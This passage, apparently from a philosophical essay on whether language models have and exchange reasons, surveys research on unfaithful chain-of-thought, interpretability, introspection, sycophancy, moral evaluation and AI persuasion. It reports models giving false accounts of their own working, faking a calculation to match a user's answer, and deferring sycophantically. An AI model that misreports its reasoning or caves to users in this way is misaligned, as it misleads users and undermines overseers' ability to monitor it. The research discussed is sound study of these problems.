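where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A mention rate of one in ten thus turns into a score of 84%, and the score can't fall as the number of attempts grows. Someone who gives her real reason in one telling out of ten isn't merely being brief in the other nine. Zaman and Srivastava reply that for the other two kinds of hint, the score hardly rose with more attempts, whereas luck should have raised it for every kind. But if the working almost never mentions a hint, luck would hardly raise the score either. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful working tended to be *longer* than faithful working, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

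The measurements are rough on both sides of this dispute. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge model by hand, they found that only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had caught 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on cases whose working contained no word from the hint, and their findings didn't change. How much the working matters may also depend on the difficulty of the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reaches this conclusion after planting errors in the working to see whether the model carries them forward.

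A model's written reasoning often helps cause its answer, but it also often leaves out other causes. Someone checking the reasoning for misconduct therefore can't conclude that there was none just because the reasoning doesn't mention any.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In 2025, interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They identified internal patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, worked out which patterns strengthen which others, and tested their findings by switching some of the patterns off.

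When asked to add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the total, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together, these results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

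That is how schools teach addition, and the training corpus must contain the method thousands of times. The model learned to explain sums by predicting people's explanations, but it learned to calculate them through whatever parameter changes reduced its training loss, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match its calculations.

The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is a false account of how it reached its answer. But the calculation it describes is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone who doubts the total can check it that way.

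In another of their examples, the model's stated working was more misleading. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model had no means of computing the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's answer, divided 4 by 5, and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the cosine the model gave changed too. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did take the root of 64, and the user's suggestion made no difference.

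The stated step about the cosine doesn't describe how the model got the number, and it gives nobody a reason to believe the result. A reader with only the text could not easily tell this step from the working for the square root, which was sound.

The researchers chose cases in which their method had worked, and they say it failed in many others. Even in the successful cases, it showed only part of the computation.

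### Whether models can report on themselves

The addition example suggests that a model's descriptions of itself are guesses based on what people write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether this is always so by changing a model's internal state and asking the model what happened. Lindsey counts a description as introspection only if it is correct, it depends on the state it describes, and the model did not infer that state by reading its own earlier output. A model may correctly write that it is a neural network only because training taught it to, which would not meet the second condition.

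To isolate the pattern for a particular word, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when it had to write about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, sometimes added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the word and identified the thought correctly.

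At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't increase how often it answered yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it say yes. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. He adds that even successful answers may include invented details, such as how the thought *felt*.

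Later work suggests that models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested an openly available model with 32 billion parameters by asking it whether someone had injected a concept earlier. The model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not anyone had, but its middle layers showed traces of detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The model correctly named concepts that were not in the training 71.2% of the time. The paper also cites a test of the simpler explanation that the model only registers that the text looks unlikely given its altered state.

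Noticing an injected concept doesn't tell a model why it made a choice. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to the question about reasons. The researchers trained models to choose between options, such as two flats, on behalf of imaginary people. Each person had randomly generated weights, so one might care a lot about quiet and little about ceiling height. The researchers then asked the models to consider ten further decisions for each person and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They compared these reports with those of models without this training, to check that the answers didn't reflect preferences the models already had. They conclude that models can describe complex internal processes that drive their decisions.

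If that is right, a model can sometimes state the reasons behind its choices with some precision, even where the corpus offers no standard answer to copy. But it may be working out how much each reason counts from how it would choose, as people sometimes find out what they want by imagining that they have lost it. The preferences are also someone else's, and the model may not share them, just as an estate agent may know exactly how much her client will pay for a quiet street without minding traffic herself.

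*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique for identifying which of a model's internal states it could put into words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity affects which words the model writes, then or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses these averages to list the words that a layer's activity at a given moment makes the model more likely to write at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

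The states that the lens picks out do more than supply words. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. The researchers compare these states to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought. One of those neuroscientists, Stanislas Dehaene, discusses the comparison in a commentary with Naccache, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They explain that the commentary grew out of several rounds of exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers. It is closer to a collaboration than to an independent test, because the study changed during those exchanges, partly in response to their questions.

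In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train it to behave differently when nobody interrupted, but its behaviour in those cases still improved, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the corresponding states, most of the improvement disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues had found that learning to explain good advice changed what a model did. The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how this could happen, since the reasons a model is ready to give can also influence its behaviour.

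The same study gives reason to expect many explanations to fail, because most of the model's processing lies outside these reportable states. If the two paths in the addition example are part of the automatic processing, the model cannot describe them and can only give the textbook method. The lens is also limited. It recognises only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the model is mostly noise.

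### Stockings, photographs and bread

People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all of them denied it.

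Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain themselves by consulting shared ideas about what would be a sensible reason, without observing what actually influenced them. They pointed out that outsiders guessing at the reasons tend to give the same answers. A shopper explaining a choice of stockings, for example, praises the knit because people expect good stockings to be well knit. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly wrote that it had carried the 1 in a sum because that is how people add.

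In a 2005 choice-blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. The volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice by features that the face they had chosen lacked. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. In a later experiment, the researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and many participants then argued for the opposite of what they had said.

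Lindsey ran a similar test. He inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", into a reply as though Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. When he asked the model about the word, it said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking the reply against a trace of what it had been about to write. The volunteers with the wrong photograph didn't make that check, or made it badly. But a stray word in a sentence is easier to spot than a similar face, so this doesn't show that models know themselves better than people do.

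The fact that a model misreports its operative reasons doesn't show that it has no reasons of its own. If an agent had reasons only when it could report them accurately, the shoppers would have had no reason for choosing anything, and neither would most people on most days.

It would be just as hasty to conclude that models have reasons because they make the same mistake as the shoppers. We believe the shoppers had reasons because they had come out to buy things, would have complained about a ladder in the nylon, and cared what they spent, not because of what they said about the stockings. A shared failure of self-report is not evidence that any of this is true of models. Psychologists and AI researchers also both look for situations in which explanations are likely to go wrong. A shopper who couldn't say why she chose the right-hand pair could no doubt have said why she had come to the shop.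 The rates of error in these studies therefore can't be used to rank people and models.

Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did about as well as the people they were guessing about, which gives some support to Korsgaard's view that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others only in degree. But her thesis about reasons concerns their force, which these experiments didn't test.

### A good reason and a real cause

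Suppose researchers repeat the conversation about the last tablet 100 times, changing only which passenger types first. They find that the chatbot always gives the tablet to whoever types first, then cites whatever medical fact supports that choice. Its explanation about Ruth's blood thinner was therefore unfaithful. But if the tablet is aspirin, her blood thinner is still just as strong a normative reason not to give it to her.

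Paul has also lost the ability to infer anything from what the chatbot leaves out. He had assumed it would tell him if his own health counted against taking the tablet, but now he knows that it looks for considerations on one side only. He can still rely on each fact he checks, but he can't expect sound advice the next time Ruth happens to type first.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, also describes a case in which the model's explanation was faithful. The researchers gave the model the symptoms of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, including high blood pressure and pain below the ribs, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It proposed visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Patterns associated with pre-eclampsia were active inside the model before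 the word had appeared. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's leading suggestion changed to loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. The stated reason therefore matched a cause of the answer, and it was also a good medical reason.

But a thermostat with a small screen could be even more faithful. Whenever it turned on the heating, it could display that the room was below 18 degrees, and this would be the exact and complete explanation every time. The researchers could confirm it by warming the sensor. Nobody would conclude that the thermostat treated the cold as a reason to heat the room.

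The model's case is far richer, because its internal state connects a diagnosis with several symptoms and competes with another diagnosis. That is good evidence that the model tracks which findings support which conclusions. A doctor who suspects pre-eclampsia has reason to ask about the patient's eyesight because the woman and her baby could die. The experiment shows that a state representing pre-eclampsia led the model to suggest the question, but the result would have been the same whether or not anything about the patient mattered to the model.

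## Whether reasons move models, and whether models' reasons move people

If reasons can be shared, a person and a model should each be able to move the other by giving reasons.

Suppose it is a Sunday in January, and the chatbot tells Paul that the evening ferry leaves at 18:40. Paul thinks it leaves at 18:10, and he might object in any of these ways:

- He quotes the company's notice that Sunday sailings leave half an hour earlier in winter.
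- He points out that the ferry to the next island leaves at 18:10.
- He writes, "No, it's 18:10. Are you sure?"

The notice is a good reason to change the answer, the other island's timetable is a bad one, and the last message is mere insistence. If the chatbot changes its answer every time, Paul's reasons don't move it, because it would have changed its answer without them. If it never changes its answer, reasons don't move it either. To show that reasons move it, a tester would have to find that it changes its answer when given good arguments and keeps it otherwise, across many questions and wordings.

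### Evidence and insistence

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with its user whatever the user says. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses four small models to test a way of distinguishing this fault from a proper change of mind. After the model answers a question, the user either names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" or supplies a note containing evidence. The test measures how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one when the user insists, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence.

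A model's rate of resisting mere insistence means little without its rate of correcting errors when shown evidence, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it always adopts the answer suggested in the user's last message, evidence will lead it to correct all 40 wrong answers, but insistence will lead it to abandon all 60 right ones. If it never changes its answers, it will keep the 60 right ones under pressure but correct none of the others. As the paper's title indicates, making a model less likely to give way can also make it worse at learning from evidence.

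In another condition, the user presents the same evidence as an opinion, beginning "I think". The evidence is just as good either way, so a model moved by reasons should respond the same way. But none of the conditions contains a bad argument, so a model could do well on both rates if it had learned to give way to anything that looks like evidence and resist anything that doesn't. Paul could still talk such a model out of a right answer by citing the wrong island's timetable.

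Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models do not defer to a user's false beliefs mainly to win approval. They found that models deferred to users even when no approval was at stake. Models also revised their answers when the information came from an outside source, and did so more when it appeared better supported. Shapira and colleagues conclude that revising answers this way is generally useful but goes wrong in sycophancy, when models give a user's word more weight than the evidence behind it deserves.

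If they are right, a sycophantic model still responds to reasons, just as someone who believes everything her doctor tells her about tax still responds to testimony, though she gives it too much weight. The finding also explains why the fault is hard to remove, since developers who teach a model to discount what users tell it may also teach it to discount the ferry notice.

It isn't always clear what counts as mere insistence. *FIGS* (2026), a set of rules for judging long conversations, uses a distinction from social psychology between conforming to be accepted and accepting what others say as evidence. It holds that a user's insistence, distress or status gives a model no reason to abandon a well-supported answer, but that a source's reliability can properly affect how much weight the model gives its word. If Paul is the ferry's captain, his saying "It's 18:10" is excellent evidence even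 if he gives no reason. A tester therefore has to establish what the model knows about the speaker before deciding whether the model should have given way.

Pressure can even improve an answer. Suppose a model thinks it 50% likely that a ferry has a café, then reads a review that ought to raise the figure to 80%. A model that underreacts to evidence might go only to 60%. If Paul, who has never been aboard, then says he is sure there is a café, the model might go to 75%. Its error has fallen from 20 points to 5, although Paul gave it no new evidence. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' changes in confidence with those that probability theory requires, and found that sycophancy usually reduced the error in models that had underreacted to the evidence and increased it in models that had overreacted. A tester who looks only at a model's final confidence may therefore mistake the effect of pressure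 for a response to reasons.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it changed its answer to agree with the user rather than because of the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which covers models that take in images as well as text, lists signs of this. For example, a model may reason from the picture to the right answer, then switch to the user's wrong answer without mentioning anything new in the picture. The absence of such signs proves less, because models often leave out what influenced them.

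*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) is an especially clear example of insistence without argument. Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 requests for practical help with something mildly questionable. Llama 3.3 rejected the premise of 77. When he added a bare instruction to keep values out of the reasoning, it resisted none, while Claude Opus 4.7 still resisted 25 and GPT-5 resisted 21. Opus mostly did the task while objecting to the instruction, whereas GPT-5 mostly withheld what the user had asked for.

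The result shows that Llama obeys instructions, not that it was persuaded. The instruction gave it no reason to think its objections were mistaken, though it may have given it a reason not to *write* them. A waiter told not to comment on customers' orders can likewise keep quiet without changing his mind about the food.

### Right answers and right grounds

Answers to moral questions often can't be checked against an outside source. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, but it is competent only if it produces them *because of* the considerations that make them appropriate.

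Suppose a test contains 50 stories about lost wallets, and in each the right thing to do is give the wallet to the man who says he dropped it. A model that always recommends this will get full marks. To find out why it recommends this, a tester could add to one story that the man had stolen the wallet an hour earlier. If the model still recommends giving it to him, its recommendations were not based on who owned the wallet.

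A model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two further problems they raise. Moral judgement depends on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of its own. Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to expose a model's failures as well as tests designed to confirm its ability.

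*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared models' moral ratings with people's on 30 scenarios from earlier research and found that they matched closely. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of *rightfully* convicted prisoners than *wrongfully* convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The models apparently relied on the scenario's overall resemblance to a familiar one and missed how the changed word affected its meaning.

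Models can also make the opposite mistake and change a verdict when nothing relevant has changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict in each story the same while varying how the story was told and how the model had to answer. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under superficial changes but shifted a great deal when the point of view changed. According to *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), social framing alone can shift a model's moral judgement, in harmful directions as well as good ones.

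But a shift isn't always a mistake. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that people's verdicts also change with how someone describes the outcome and how closely the people in the story are related. Some of these differences matter morally, since a father owes his own child more than a stranger's. It can also matter who tells the story. If Jon describes his quarrel with his brother, a sensible listener allows for what Jon may have left out. So before testers can say a model responded to something irrelevant, they have to decide what is relevant, and reasonable people sometimes disagree about that.

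Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can pick out the relevant facts themselves. They first had 590 people compare pairs of answers to 12 short moral stories from published research. The answers came from six models and from people with no training in philosophy. Four of the six models did better than the human respondents at identifying what mattered morally, and none did significantly worse at any of the five skills tested.

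The lead was modest. The best model at identifying relevant features, GPT-4o, scored 0.33 on a scale where

chance of beating the human answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

which comes to about 58%. On the other hand, Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were up against better answers than a typical person would give.

But published stories contain little besides the relevant facts. In real life, Ruth might mention her blood thinner between a complaint about the tea and a long account of her seat reservation. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, several of the models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the reversal shows that the earlier stories had made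 the task much easier for the models by leaving out most irrelevant facts.

Models may also misjudge the relative strength of reasons. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 dilemmas with serious consequences, such as which patient should get a kidney. They described the values of an imaginary "Character A" and asked models whether A would find an action acceptable. When A recognised both sides but put one first, GPT-5 answered correctly 95% of the time. When A gave both sides equal weight, so that the right answer was "Ambiguous", GPT-5 was correct only 24% of the time, worse than guessing among the three options, and Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 51% of the time.

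GPT-5 could therefore usually tell which of two considerations outweighed the other, but it seldom recognized when neither did. Someone who assumes that one side must always outweigh the other will reach a verdict in every dilemma and find reasons for it. But the task was to work out what mattered to Character A, and a model might do this well or badly without giving those considerations any weight itself.

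### Defending a verdict

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried to test moral reasoning without deciding in advance which verdicts are right. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer and asked each model to defend whatever it concluded. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model gives its reasoning, its verdict and a justification.
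2. A judge model identifies the kind of argument the answer uses, and asks the questions that this kind of argument invites.
3. The model answers them.
4. Two judge models score the answers on whether the claims are believable, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give sufficient grounds for it.

Suppose a model concludes that Paul should have the last tablet because the tablet might harm Ruth. This is an argument from consequences, so the judge would ask how likely the harm is, what evidence supports it, and whether giving Paul the tablet would also have bad consequences. The judge would apply these steps separately to the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it.

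The models kept to the point almost every time. Most failures concerned the sufficiency of the grounds, and two models accounted for about two thirds of them:

| Model | Scored defences with at least one failure | Steadiness of position (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 |
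| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 |

Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and more expressions of doubt. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences. Far more often, they narrowed their claims or added conditions.

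Claude's score looks bad, but it's hard to say what Claude did wrong. A reasonable person narrows her claim when a question exposes a weakness in her argument, but someone who qualifies everything as soon as she meets resistance makes discussion pointless. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't separate justified narrowing from evasion. They add that when someone owes a justification to a person who can accept or reject it, a concession may be a step towards agreement, though their test included nobody who could accept a concession.

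The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models being evaluated. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude about how often Claude's defences fell short, so that result wasn't simply due to Claude grading itself harshly. GPT-5.4 came out best, but it was one of the judges, and it was judged only on its justifications because its reasoning was encrypted.

Henselmans and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning withstood questioning slightly better than their public justifications. On at least one dilemma in five, each model used a different kind of argument in its justification than in its reasoning. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to about 16% of the justifications. A reader who sees only the justification may therefore be answering an argument that played a smaller part in the model's reasoning.

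The results are evidence against the view that models' moral arguments fail at the first question. But a model might answer questions well without being moved by reasons, just as a good barrister can answer questions about whichever side she is paid to represent. To show that reasons move a model, the test would also need to compare its responses to questions that expose a real flaw with its responses to questions that only seem to.

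### Owning a withdrawal

Muhammad examined whether a model takes back a claim after learning something incompatible with it. His evidence, published in a student journal, is one conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that governments should regulate them instead, partly because adults should be free to choose their relationships and partly because AI companions can provide "genuine comfort". He then asked Claude to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude called these concerns serious and recommended stronger regulation, but it still opposed a ban, arguing that governments regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that if companies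 exploit lonely people, Claude needs to justify the comparison with social media. He also thinks Claude should have reconsidered its point about free choice, because a company that manipulates people shapes their choices.

Finally, he told Claude to suppose long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban more defensible, but it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. In Muhammad's view, Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her commitments without revising its own.

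But the studies were imaginary, and it is reasonable to answer an imaginary finding with an "if". If Claude had withdrawn its claim because a user mentioned unnamed studies, a researcher looking for sycophancy might have counted that as giving in without evidence. Muhammad could reply that Claude should have accepted the finding for the sake of argument and then stated the conclusion as its own. That is a fair demand, but meeting it would have changed only a few words in one answer.

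A better test would be whether Claude's concession changes its later answers. Muhammad could have shown Claude a real study, waited until it accepted the finding, and then, ten questions later, asked what it would recommend to a lonely friend. If it again promised comfort without qualification, it would not have withdrawn its earlier claim, however well it had phrased the concession. Muhammad stresses that a revision should bind a speaker afterwards, and that people who fail his test can later be held to what they said.

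### Giving a model reasons for its rules

Kutasov and colleagues found that a model behaved better after training on examples that explained good behaviour. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, asked whether reasons also help when they appear only in a model's instructions. Fukui ran over 600 simulations in Japanese and English, using four models. In each, ten agents running on the same model talked for 16 turns while an automated facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents had either no ethical instructions, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of a reflective moral character. They wrote private monologues as well as public remarks, and Fukui used an index meant to capture the gap between the two.

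With Llama 3.3 in Japanese, rules without reasons widened the gap, and adding reasons narrowed it. Fukui calls this a full replication of his earlier results, but the Llama data came from that earlier study, so they don't independently support its results. None of the other three models showed the same pattern. In English, adding reasons moved the index in the opposite direction for Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though neither effect was significant after correction for the number of tests. The study therefore gives no general reason to think that a model follows a rule better, or more sincerely, when its instructions explain the rule.

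Fukui, who cites Korsgaard among his inspirations, also measured "deliberation depth". The measure only counts phrases such as "from her perspective" and "another option would be". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 44 in English and GPT-4o mini scored 4, although GPT-4o mini repeated more of the wording of its instructions than any other model. This is a reason not to judge a model by how well it repeats its rules. But long answers contain more of the counted phrases, and after an adjustment for length, Qwen3 did at least as well as Claude in English. A model can also use these phrases without considering whether a desire is a reason to act, which is what Korsgaard's thinking self does. Fukui himself calls the measures exploratory and coarse.

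### How models persuade people

The evidence that models' arguments move people is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or a model that was arguing for it, and then rated it again. The table gives the average change, compared with people who had chatted with a model about something non-political:

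| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 14 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the positions they would defend, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

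Models had a clear advantage in volume. They wrote about 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

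The number of *accurate* claims accounted for less (75%). Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims it had made. This isn't surprising, since they could hardly check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation.

Persuasion doesn't have to work through good reasons. If a model tells Marta that a policy has halved waiting times in Norway, and she believes it, she has what looks to her like a reason to support the policy. She treats the claim as a reason and considers what it would support if it were true. But if waiting times have in fact doubled, there is no such reason. Her change of mind shows that she could use what the model wrote, but not that it was true or that she weighed it well.

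Persuading people also doesn't show that a model holds the view it defends. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models which position to defend. The debaters chose theirs by a group vote, but they picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, which needn't be the ones they believed. Competitive debaters learn to argue for whichever side they are given, so an audience can be convinced by a debater without learning what she thinks. A model may have no view at all, even if it persuades more people than a debater does.

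In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. If charities do save lives, the model gave people a good normative reason to donate, but it wouldn't follow that a child's illness mattered to the model.

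When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. People forget good arguments too, so this decline doesn't mean that the original reasons were bad.

### What hearers credit the model with

In the fundraising experiment, participants also rated the model as more empathetic and better at arguing than the fundraisers. In an earlier experiment, when the AI had to write slowly and briefly, people rated it 7.5 points more human but felt 6.8 points less understood. Writing this way doesn't change the model or its values, so these ratings reflect how a conversation feels and are weak evidence about the model's mind, if it has one.

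In a 2024 study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States how far they thought ChatGPT could have subjective experiences. Two thirds gave it more than the lowest score on a 100-point scale. That includes people who thought it only barely possible, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of Americans believe ChatGPT is conscious. The question was also about experience rather than reasons, and someone might credit a chatbot with excellent reasons while being sure that it feels nothing. Even if everybody credited it with both, they could all be wrong. On Brandom's view, how people treat a speaker helps determine its standing, but treating it as a speaker requires holding it to what it says, not just giving it a high score.

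A hearer can also go wrong by treating a model as an independent witness. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what she is told. Suppose Paul thinks it 60% likely that his ferry company is unpunctual. If it is, 80% of its sailings are late, and if it isn't, 30% are. He tells the chatbot what he suspects, and it replies with three examples of late sailings. If they were a random sample, his odds should change as follows:

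new odds = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.3)³ ≈ 28 to 1

He would then be about 97% sure. But if the chatbot picked late sailings *because* Paul suspected the company, it would have found three whether or not he was right, so he should still be 60% sure.

Each example may be true, and Paul's arithmetic is correct. He and the model seem to have exchanged reasons, but the model only repeated his suspicion back to him with examples, and he mistook it for independent evidence.

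### Deliberating in groups

If people and models can respond to each other's reasons, models might also take part in collective decisions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) studied 1,980 simulated groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy. The agents rated a list of considerations and ranked the policy options. Two thirds of the groups then discussed the topic for two rounds, after which agents in every group repeated the ratings and rankings.

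By one automated measure, which scores how respectful, engaged and well justified a discussion is, the models did about as well as people, with 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98. But polite people who give reasons may still not reason together. Flechtner therefore also used an index that compares how far participants agree about the considerations with how far they agree about the policies:

index = 1 − 2 × average difference between the two kinds of agreement

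Suppose Marta's and Jon's ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.6. If their policy rankings also have a correlation of 0.6, the difference is zero and their index is 1. If their rankings have a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 0.5 and their index is 0. They can have a high index without agreeing about anything, as long as they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations.

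Human assemblies raised this index by about 0.10 on average. The models, given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, raised it by about 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, and their index fell on more contested questions, such as whether to restrict begging in Uppsala. The comparison is a little unfair because the models had only two rounds of messages, and citizens' assemblies usually have far more time.

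The models also had less to discuss. Their initial views were only about a third as diverse as those of human participants, and Flechtner reports that they rarely defended incompatible positions. They mostly elaborated on different parts of a view they already shared. If five agents agree from the start, their agreement at the end is poor evidence of whether they can move one another by reasons.

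Flechtner tried to fix this by running 60 more discussions in which the agents had value profiles based on real participants. The agents' views were now more diverse than people's, but the index didn't improve. People in the human assemblies converged more on the policies than on the considerations, whereas the agents converged on the considerations but left their policy rankings about as far apart as before. Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions. That would be a serious defect in a deliberator, though the pilot covered only three topics and two models.

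Models can also mediate between people instead of replacing them. The Habermas Machine, a system that Michael Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, collects people's opinions, writes statements that the group might endorse, and revises them in response to criticism. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner objects that this preference shows people found the wording acceptable, not that they engaged with one another's reasons.

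The objection is similar to Korsgaard's example of the teacher and student, who on the egoist's account only exchange decisions until their decisions happen to coincide. The Habermas Machine could work the same way. If Ruth and Paul each tell it what they want and both approve the statement it writes, they may agree about the last tablet without either having considered the other's headache.
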